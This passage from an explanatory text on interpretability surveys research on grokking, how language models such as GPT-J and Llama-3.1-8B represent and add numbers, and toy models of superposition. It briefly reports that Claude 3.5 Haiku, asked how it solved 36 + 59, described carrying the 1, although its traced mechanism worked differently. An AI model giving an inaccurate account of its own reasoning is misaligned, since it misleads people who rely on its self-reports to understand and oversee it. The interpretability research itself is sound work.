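A small experiment by Nanda and colleagues helps distinguish grokking from sudden learning in general. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to predict repeated stretches in random sequences. When every step used new sequences, induction heads formed suddenly, but training loss and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking. When the network was trained repeatedly on only 512 sequences, it memorised them first and generalised later. The same was true of five-digit addition, where grokking occurred with a fixed set of 700 sums but not with an almost unlimited supply.

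Nanda and colleagues suggest that a circuit forms suddenly because its parts are of little use without one another. While the previous-token head is rough, improving the induction head lowers the loss only slightly, and vice versa. As each head gets better, improving the other lowers the loss more, so progress accelerates. This acceleration doesn't require memorisation. Limited data adds the long delay, because the network can memorise its training examples before the general circuit has formed.

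By this account, the formation of induction heads in language models is sudden learning but not grokking. The modular addition network had gone through its training sums about 9,400 times before cleanup began, while pretraining repeats most text far less often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model's loss on a passage can level off before the model has seen it. The model must then rely on patterns from other text, which would have counted as generalisation in earlier studies of grokking.

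The delays in OLMoE and in the grammar experiments may be real, but they could have simpler explanations. Some material may be harder to learn, and models may learn familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones. To show that a language model groks as the modular addition network does, researchers would have to separate the components that store particular examples from those that handle new ones, and find that the general components already work before accuracy rises. They could start with the attention heads Muckatira and colleagues identified, which increasingly attend to the word that determines the correct grammar. Muckatira and colleagues did not ablate these heads.

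## Testing whether language models add in the same way

Language models can't add in quite the same way as the modulo 113 network, because ordinary sums don't wrap around. That network treats a sum of 130 as 17, but a language model has to tell the two apart. A language model also learns about numbers from text, where they are written in base 10, and it has usually seen a lot of text before anyone tests it on sums.

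### Rough size and last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers no larger than 260, until it answered 99.7 per cent of held-out questions correctly. They applied the unembedding separately to the output of each attention and MLP module to see which answers it made more likely.

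Some parts raised the logits of all numbers close to the right answer. Others raised the logits of numbers that share a remainder with it. For "15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers. A Fourier transform of the logits showed that the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (A period is the number of steps in a full turn, so frequency 14 in the modulo 113 network has a period of 113/14, or about 8.1.)

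Neither kind of information has to be precise on its own. If a model has narrowed the answer to within 4 of 108 and also has its last digit, 8, only 108 fits, so the long waves only need to separate 108 from 98 and 118.

To check that the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of the attention parts, the MLP parts or both. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

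| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes also fit the explanation. Without long waves in its MLPs, it was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without short waves in its attention parts, it got the rough size right, with an error of less than 6.

This experiment reaches causal use on the scale of six levels of transfer, but in a model with extra training on addition. Zhou and colleagues found logits with similar periods in GPT-J and Phi-2, which had no such training and were given only four worked examples in the prompt. Of GPT-J's wrong answers, 93 per cent were off by a multiple of 10, as were 73 per cent of Phi-2's and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the evidence for those two models concerns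 only the outward phenomenon.

### Where the waves come from

GPT-2-XL seems to have acquired its waves from text, whereas the modulo 113 network developed them by learning sums. When Zhou and colleagues trained the GPT-2-XL architecture on addition from random weights, it reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, showed no strong short waves and was often wrong by one. GPT-2 small reached 54 per cent. They then trained GPT-2 small from scratch again, but with fixed number embeddings taken from a pretrained model, and its accuracy rose to 100 per cent with all five random seeds.

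A wave in the embeddings is weak evidence of arithmetic, though. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including word embeddings that predate the transformer. The peaks even appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

Researchers trained several networks with about 300 million weights on the same text to see when the periodic patterns in number embeddings are usable. In the transformer, a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding with a score of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In an LSTM, an older kind of network without attention, the embeddings had a larger period-10 peak in their Fourier spectrum, but the probe did no better than chance.

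The peak measures only how far apart the group averages are, for example the average embeddings of numbers ending in 7 and numbers ending in 8. If the numbers within each group are scattered widely in the same directions, the groups overlap and a linear probe can't separate them. Fu and colleagues proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to succeed. They also replaced every number in the training text with a random one, while preserving how often each number appeared overall. The peaks remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance, so the usable structure must come from the contexts numbers appear in.

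Fu and colleagues list the studies of the modulo 113 network and GPT-2-XL among those that inferred too much from Fourier peaks. This objection is fair for claims based on embeddings alone, but it is weaker against these two studies, because both also found that removing the waves made accuracy collapse.

### The number helix

Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish 8 from 108, so in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) added a straight line and a longer wave to the description. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without further training, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent correctly.

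Their formula for the residual stream at the token for a number *a* is

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The bracket contains nine values, one for the line and two for each period. *C* is a fitted matrix with one column for each value, and each column is a direction in the residual stream. With a single period of 10, the shape would be a spiral staircase with ten steps per turn. The numbers 3, 13 and 23 would be directly above one another, differing only in height. The full formula has four circles, one for each period, that share one line.

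To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number. At that number's token, they replaced the residual stream with the formula's value for the right number, then measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. For comparison, they did the same with the real activations, a nine-term polynomial, and principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the nine directions along which the activations vary most. They then repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

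| Task | Real activations | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

PCA is a demanding comparison because it can use any structure in the activations, even structure no one can interpret. The helix does better than PCA on addition, subtraction and telling whether a number is even, but worse on division, multiplication and the small equation. GPT-J's representation of numbers therefore probably contains something the helix leaves out.

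The controls for addition are convincing. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, and one fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still outperformed PCA on the rest. Ablating the helix directions did about as much damage as ablating the whole residual stream at that token. The choice of periods is less well supported. The peak at period 2 appears in a Fourier transform of the numbers 0 to 359 but disappears when 360 is included, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose a period of 100 partly because people count in tens.

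They also asked why a model would use circles to add when it also represents numbers along a line. A straight line explains 99.7 per cent of the variance in the 50 main dimensions of GPT-J's number representations. But adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 per cent right. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that even small errors can change the answer, whereas on a circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart.

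### How GPT-J divides the work

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered from 0.

| Layers | What happens at the final position |
|---|---|
| 9 to 14 | Attention heads bring in the helices for *a* and *b* |
| 14 to 18 | MLPs, with some help from heads, produce the helix for *a* + *b* |
| 19 to 27 | MLPs and a few heads turn that helix into logits |

Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads restored 84 per cent of the effect of all the heads together. Eleven of them mainly carry *a* and *b*, five write *a* + *b* to the logits, and four handle all three. The MLPs matter more than the heads. At some layers, the nine-term helix for *a* + *b* described the final position better than 27 PCA directions did. About 1 per cent of the MLP neurons were enough to answer 80 per cent of the prompts, and replacing the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves preserved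 about three quarters of their performance.

Nearly three quarters of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last stage, the step from helix to logits, where the strongest wave has a period of 10 and so also favours the numbers ten above and ten below the answer. A failure to carry does not seem to explain the errors, because when the model's answer was 10 too low, the last digits of *a* and *b* were no more likely than usual to add up to 10 or more.

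Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm. Their evidence supports most of its steps, but they couldn't isolate the decisive one, in which the angles are added. They suspect that layers 14 to 18 do this with the usual trigonometric identities. A different method, such as one based on the midpoints of the Pizza algorithm, could also produce a helix for *a* + *b*. The results therefore establish the representation and its causal use, but only part of the computation. The evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for *a* + *b* restored less of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's different type of MLP might lead to a modified algorithm.

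### Addition as a collection of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and came to a very different conclusion. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

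Their main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in Llama-3-8B activates strongly when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. No single neuron determines the answer, but more of them raise the logit of 158 than that of any other candidate.

In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the 16 later layers were enough to do arithmetic well. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of these 3,200 neurons to at least one type of rule. But they drew up the types by looking at neurons' activation patterns and counted an overlap of 60 per cent as a match, which makes the figure less impressive. They acknowledge that people may impose their own categories in this way.

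The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on questions to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on other questions. Removing neurons for several of the rules that apply to a particular question did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons for rules that don't apply. In Pythia, the rules emerged gradually during training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

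Anthropic's researchers described something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They used *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's MLPs with a more interpretable network trained to imitate them and then traces how that network's features affect one another. For 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1.

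The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no visible sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses one mechanism for the last digit, although the features belong to the imitation rather than to the model's own neurons.

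### Whether rules and rotations are rival explanations

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same activity at different levels. The activity of a neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 8 can be described as a rule or as a wave with a period of 10 and a sharp peak. The activity of a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 matches one section of a much longer wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the inputs of GPT-J's neurons, while Nikankin and colleagues classified the outputs, after the activation function has removed or flattened part of the wave. The rough path and the last-digit path in Claude also resemble the long and short waves that Zhou and colleagues removed from GPT-2-XL.

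Nikankin and colleagues accept the findings about Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism. They are right about scope, since their rules cover all four arithmetic operations, while the helix performs worse than PCA on multiplication and division. Roughly 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation are important only for that operation.

The two explanations still differ on how the neurons work together. If the neurons are independent rules, each should make sense by itself, and the arrangement of their outputs shouldn't matter much. If they add angles, neurons with the same period should write to the same two-dimensional plane, and their combined output should point to the position of the sum on that period's circle. Testing this requires looking at groups of neurons, as researchers did in a 2026 study of months, weekdays and hours.

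### Months on a circle

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. A circle needs two directions, so this finding conflicts with the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. Such circles can arise just from which words occur together in text, so finding one doesn't show that a model calculates with it.

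Still, the modulo 113 network suggests an obvious way to add using a circle of months. If January is at 30 degrees and December at 360, August is at 240. Adding six months to August means rotating by 180 degrees to 420, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or February. If Llama-3.1-8B worked this way, it would be adding modulo 12 just as the toy network adds modulo 113.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They asked similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour times, with offsets of up to two full cycles. Llama's accuracy alone is evidence against a simple rotation.

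| Task | Offset up to one cycle | Offset in the second cycle | Sum stays within the cycle | Sum passes the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 51% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 45% | 100% | 61% |

If the months are arranged on a circle, counting four months forward from November should be as easy as counting four months forward from January. The November problem is harder for Llama, as if the months formed a list that ends in December.

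### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues propose that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for any two numbers, and then converts 14 into February. Adding on a 12-month circle would also give February, so researchers need to look at the intermediate result to tell the two methods apart. Ordinary addition distinguishes 14 from 2, whereas they are the same point on the circle.

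They first found where the model brings the two inputs together. For each task, they searched for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information, and tested them with interchange interventions, which copy activations along only those directions from one prompt to another. For instance, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, two months after October.

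Just before the MLP in layer 18, these swaps worked in 93 to 99 per cent of held-out cases for the starting point and 96 to 99 per cent for the offset, across the three cyclic tasks. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower. By then, copying a different set of directions transferred the answer in 85 per cent of cases for months, 98 per cent for weekdays and 94 per cent for hours. The MLP in layer 18 therefore does much of the computation that combines the two inputs. Probes found Llama's circle of months at the token for the starting month, but at the final position, where the model combines the inputs, they couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, after that MLP.

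The most telling experiments copy activations between ordinary sums and questions about months:

- From "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the copied activations should make the model answer February. Across sums, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without any intervention. For each of the three cyclic tasks, the success rate was at least 40 per cent.
- From "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, they should make it answer 14. Across questions about months, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time. It never answered with a month.

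Feucht and colleagues found the directions for sums and for months separately, so the search did not force the two to be interchangeable. The model also gave different numbers for questions with the same answer, such as 3 and 15 for two questions whose answer is March, whereas a calculation modulo 12 would have given 3 for both.

The extra 100 is a clue to the code. Feucht and colleagues found waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in the layer 18 activations. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same position on every circle. The calculation for August looks like this on three of the circles:

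| Period | 6 | 8 | Sum of the angles | Position of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 144° |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 252° |

The number 14 is at the same position as 4 and 24 on the circle with period 10, but opposite both on the circle with period 20. No circle in this calculation has a period of 12.

Some wrong answers come from converting the sum to a month rather than from the addition. For "Twenty months after October", the model should add 20 to 10 to get 30, then convert 30 to June. For 63 per cent of the month questions that Llama answered incorrectly, copying the activations into an ordinary addition problem still revealed the right total.

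### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition in this layer to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of its MLP. They chose the neurons that write most strongly to the directions that carry the sum, with a cutoff set by eye. The table gives the model's accuracy when they set either these neurons or all the others in the MLP to zero. For the cyclic tasks, it covers offsets of up to one cycle.

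| Task | No change | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

The model uses 16 of these neurons for the months task and 15 for the weekdays task, and it also uses them for ordinary addition. When only the 28 neurons were kept, most of the additional mistakes in ordinary sums involved two large numbers, so the list probably misses some neurons with long periods.

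Llama's MLPs are gated, which makes multiplication easier than in the modulo 113 network. Each neuron calculates two weighted sums of its input, passes one through an activation function and multiplies the result by the other. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the offset. One neuron's first factor responds to starting times that are multiples of 5, such as 15:00, and its second to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on.

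On its own, that neuron looks like a rule in Nikankin and colleagues' sense. But the neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the plane for its own period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs within each group add up to an arrow that points approximately to 22 on that group's circle. We would expect this if the model adds angles, and it supplies the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. The account is still less complete than the one for the modulo 113 network, because it comes mostly from activation patterns, and nobody has derived the size of the error from the weights.

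Two of the 28 neurons track the shortest waves, which distinguish even sums from odd ones. Removing just those two shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

### Where the evidence is weaker

Feucht and colleagues also changed the waves directly. They trained probes on ordinary sums to find the sine and cosine directions for each period, then used those directions in the cyclic tasks to replace one sum with another. In "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average this worked for all the tasks, although the probes' training data contained no months.

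But the new waves had to be ten times as large as the model's own. Even then, results varied between prompts, and the intervention largely failed for "three months after January". Other information in the residual stream presumably still pushes the model towards the original answer. The experiment shows that the waves affect the output, but it doesn't show that they alone determine it.

Another problem is that two experiments imply different numberings for the weekdays. Copying activations gave consistent results only if Monday counted as 5, but changing the waves worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues can't explain the difference. The ablations do show that the same neurons matter for weekdays.

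The researchers also don't explain how the later layers turn 14 into February. Llama doesn't seem to have a general method for taking remainders. When they asked it directly for sums modulo 7, 12 and 24, it did poorly, and worse than on equivalent questions about days, months and hours. This suggests the conversion is specific to each concept, perhaps a learned association between 14 and February. The whole mechanism is known only in Llama-3.1-8B, and only for questions that count forwards.

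### What carried over from the modulo 113 network

| In the modulo 113 network | In language models |
|---|---|
| A few waves represent each number | Yes, in several models, and removing or replacing the waves changes the answers |
| Attention and MLPs add the angles | Probably, with the most direct evidence from layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B |
| The waves fit the cycle of the task | No, Llama uses periods such as 5 and 10 even for months |
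| The answer needs no separate conversion | No, Llama first reaches 14 and then February |
| The waves come from practising sums | Mostly not, since pretraining on text already produces them |

The toy model therefore helped researchers decide what to look for, but it was a poor guide to how a language model would solve the most similar task. Someone reasoning from the modulo 113 network would have wrongly predicted a rotation with period 12. Nanda was right, though, that the Fourier techniques might help to explain how language models add.

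The periods differ because the symbols in the toy task have no digits, so any wave that repeats after 113 steps will do, while language models learn from text, where people write numbers in base 10, which favours periods of 2, 5 and 10. Unlike a small network trained only on months, a model that has already learned to add in base 10 can reuse the same neurons for months and hours, and only has to convert the result at the end.

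Tokenisation also affects how a model adds. Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so it must produce a sum up to 999 in one step. Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that it must need additional steps to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for models that read one digit at a time. But tokenisation doesn't fully determine the method. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes earlier work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that store a three-digit number as one token.

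Tokenisation can turn ordinary addition into modular addition. If a long number is split into blocks of three digits, the model has to calculate each block of the answer modulo 1,000 and carry anything left over. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on such sums, and the models developed circular representations. When every answer fitted into one token, the models could use other strategies, and whether circles appeared depended on the optimiser. Zhou and colleagues used only single-token answers, which may be why they found no short waves in the models they trained from scratch.

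## Building a model that stores more features than it has dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built their superposition model to explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features, even unrelated ones. To test whether a network would do this, they trained one on features they had chosen.

### Roots in compressed sensing and word embeddings

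Mathematicians already knew that a short vector can hold the contents of a long one if the long one is mostly zeros. Compressed sensing recovers n numbers from fewer than n measurements, each a weighted sum of all the numbers. This is impossible in general, but if at most k of the numbers are nonzero, about k log(n/k) suitable measurements are enough. For 10 nonzero numbers among 10,000, the formula gives about 70, up to a constant factor. Also, a space with m dimensions can have only m directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with m.

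Word embeddings suggested that networks might store properties as directions. Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that the embedding of "king", minus that of "man", plus that of "woman", is close to the embedding of "queen". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) credits a 2018 paper by Arora and colleagues, on words with several senses, with the first discussion in modern deep learning of networks storing many features in superposition. Olah and colleagues developed the idea into the "superposition hypothesis" in 2020. Elhage and colleagues, who acknowledge this earlier work, then trained a network in which superposition was clearly visible.

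### The features, the network and the loss

Each number in the input x is the strength of one feature. A feature's strength is 0 with probability 1 − p, and otherwise it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In the basic experiments, the features are independent and all have the same p. Each feature has an importance I, which determines how much an error in that feature counts.

These choices reflect three assumptions about real data. Most features are rare (few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example), there are more useful features than neurons, and some features matter more than others. Elhage and colleagues think of x as the activations of an imaginary larger network that has one neuron for every feature.

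The model compresses the n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, reads each feature back along its own direction, as in the earlier example of redness and roundness. The bias b adds a constant to each reading before the ReLU.

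Training adjusts W and b to lower the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The ten-weight model mentioned earlier has five features and two dimensions. When the features are always active, it stores the two most important ones in a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is active with probability p = 0.2, it stores four features in two pairs of opposite directions and drops only the least important. At p = 0.1, it stores all five in directions that form a pentagon.

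Larger versions behave similarly. With 20 features and five dimensions, as p falls, the less important features begin to share dimensions first, followed by the more important ones. With 80 features and 20 dimensions, the result looked like an enlarged copy of this one.

### What the ReLU changes

Without the ReLU, the model never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse they are. For a slightly simplified version of this linear model, the loss is proportional to

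Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the sum on the right covers all pairs of different features. The sum on the left is the cost of not representing features, and a feature contributes nothing to it if its direction has length 1. The sum on the right is the cost of interference. It is zero only if all the directions are at right angles, and it counts positive and negative overlaps equally. For a linear model, the interference from an extra feature always costs at least as much as representing that feature saves. The best solution is to keep the m most important features and drop the rest, much as principal component analysis would.

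With the ReLU, the interference cost changes. If feature i is the only active one and has strength 1, the error in the reading of feature j is

ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)

If the two directions have a negative overlap, the ReLU sets the inactive feature's output to zero, so the interference causes no error. A slightly negative bias also removes interference from small positive overlaps, but it weakens the outputs of active features too, so the model has to lengthen their directions to compensate.

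As p falls, inputs with several active features become rare faster than inputs with only one. With five features and p = 0.1, exactly one is active in 33 per cent of inputs and two or more in 8 per cent. At p = 0.01, the figures are 4.8 and 0.1 per cent. The interference that ReLU can't remove occurs mostly when several features are active at once, so sparsity makes it rare.

### Two features in one dimension

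The smallest case is simple enough to work out by hand. The model has a single number, h, to represent two equally important features. It can store both with opposite signs, or keep one and drop the other.

To store two features as opposites, the model uses W = [1, −1] and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). For the input (0.8, 0), h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. For the input (0.8, 0.3), h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both are too low by 0.3. The outputs are wrong only when both features are active, and then each is too low by the smaller of the two strengths.

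The smaller of two random strengths is greater than t with probability (1 − t)², so the average of its square is

∫ 2t(1 − t)² dt = 1/6

with t running from 0 to 1. The two errors together come to 1/3, and both features are active with probability p². Storing the features as opposites therefore costs

p²/3

If the model instead keeps one feature and drops the other, the best it can do for the dropped feature is to output its average, p/2, every time. The average square of the feature is p/3, so the cost is the variance:

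p/3 − p²/4

Sharing is better when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 from sharing and about 0.031 from dropping a feature, or about nine times as much. This advantage grows as features become rarer, because the loss from sharing shrinks in proportion to p², while the loss from dropping a feature shrinks only roughly in proportion to p.

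In a linear model, storing the features in opposite directions would make the second output −0.8 for the input (0.8, 0). Even with the best weights and biases, the loss would be p/3 − p²/4, which is no lower than the loss from dropping one of the features, for any p.

The threshold of 4/7 depends on how strong the features are when they are active. Shi and colleagues work through the same problem with features that are either 0 or 1. Sharing then gives a loss of 2p². Dropping a feature gives a loss of p if the model always outputs 0 for it, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. If the model outputs the dropped feature's average instead, the loss is p − p² and the threshold is 1/3.

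### Sudden changes between strategies

Elhage and colleagues mapped what happens when the two features are not equally important. They kept the importance of one at 1, varied the importance of the other from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten models, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The resulting diagram has three regions, in which the extra feature is not represented, shares the dimension, or occupies it alone.

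The hand calculation predicts similar regions. If the extra feature has importance I, the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4) when the model drops that feature, p/3 − p²/4 when it drops the original feature, and (1 + I)p²/6 when the two share a dimension. Comparing these losses gives the following boundaries.

| p | Dropping the extra feature is best | Sharing is best | Dropping the original feature is best |
|---|---|---|---|
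| 0.5 | I below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| 0.3 | I below 0.24 | 0.24 to 4.2 | above 4.2 |
| 0.1 | I below 0.06 | 0.06 to 17.5 | above 17.5 |

At each boundary two strategies have the same loss, so the lowest achievable loss changes smoothly while the best weights jump from one arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They found it encouraging because it means superposition can disappear completely under some conditions rather than only weaken. They then proposed three ways to remove it.

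The three strategies don't cover every possibility. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for all possible weights in a model without biases. When features are dense and both are important, the best solution sometimes gives both a weight of about 0.71, so that each output is the average of the two strengths. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. Averaging gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping a feature and outputting its average, so it makes up for the missing bias. McGrath also found that some of the transitions are gradual, which explains a blurry area in the diagram from the trained models.

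*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) explains the jumps by treating dimensions as a limited resource divided among features. Each feature's share, or capacity, ranges from zero to one dimension, and the shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. If giving a feature more capacity has diminishing returns, several features can have partial shares at the lowest loss. Moving capacity between them wouldn't help, because a little more would be equally useful to each. If the returns increase instead, it is better to give some features a whole dimension and others nothing.

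"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" works out exactly when features share dimensions in a different toy model, which has to output a weighted sum of the squares of its features and has fewer neurons than features. For features that average zero, the answer depends on their kurtosis, which is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. Sharing helps only if the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature that is active with probability p, and uniform between −1 and 1 when active, has a kurtosis of 1.8/p, so sharing helps only if the feature is active less than 60 per cent of the time. At p = 0.1, a feature shares dimensions if its importance is between 12 and 100 per cent of the level at which it would get a whole dimension to itself.

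### Measuring a feature's share of a dimension

To measure these shares in trained models, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1 and the sum covers every feature j, including i itself. If no other direction overlaps with Wᵢ, the result is 1. Shi and colleagues show that this is the same quantity as the capacity in the budget argument, although Scherlis's team wrote the formula differently.

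When Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features' dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions. Each fraction corresponds to a regular shape formed by a small group of features.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps of one feature with the others | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 twice | 2/3 |
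| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 three times | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 2/5 |

For the triangle, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Other features had a dimensionality of 3/8, in groups of eight that form a twisted cube called a square antiprism. Opposite pairs were especially common, and over a wide range of p the models had almost exactly two features per dimension.

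The triangle shows why such shapes suit a ReLU. If one feature is active with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and ReLU restores the input exactly. If two are active with strength 1, their readings fall to 1/2 each. If all three are equally strong, their directions add up to zero, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one. A pentagon fits more features into the same two dimensions, but some of them overlap positively, so it needs a negative bias.

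In a space with 30 dimensions, a model can place many of these small shapes at right angles to one another. For example, five features in three dimensions split into a triangle in a plane and a pair pointing in opposite directions along the line perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2, so the five total 3. Features in one shape don't interfere with features in the other, so fewer errors can add up when several features are active.

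Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Spectral Superposition* that something like this has to happen when the model uses all its capacity. Each feature then lies within one of several perpendicular subspaces, and the features in each subspace are spread evenly over all its directions, an arrangement called a tight frame. If the features in a subspace have equal lengths, each one's dimensionality is the subspace's number of dimensions divided by its number of features, which explains the simple fractions.

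The shapes depend on the model, though. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share dimensions form a single large group with much less order. Real features also differ in p and importance, which distorts the shapes. Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions with p = 0.05 and gradually made one rarer. At first the pentagon stretched. When the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution became to drop it and arrange the other four as two opposite pairs.

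Results from compressed sensing imply an upper limit on how many features a model can store. With a fixed p, adding features also increases the number active at the same time, so the limit grows only in proportion to the model's number of dimensions. It is about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001, up to a constant factor. The toy model should store fewer, because compressed sensing solves a new optimisation problem for every input, while the model uses only one matrix multiplication and a ReLU.

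### Features that occur together

Features in real data are rarely independent. For example, an image that contains fur is likely to contain ears and eyes too. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained models on groups of features that were always active together and on groups in which only one feature could be active at a time.

The models usually gave two features opposite directions if they were never active together, since that arrangement never causes an error. It would cause an error every time for features that always occur together, so the models placed those at right angles where possible. In a model with ten dimensions and two groups of ten such features, each group had its own set of nearly perpendicular directions, and the overlap was between the groups.

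When there wasn't enough room for right angles, features that occur together ended up side by side, or the model merged them. With three such pairs in two dimensions, the outcome depended on p:

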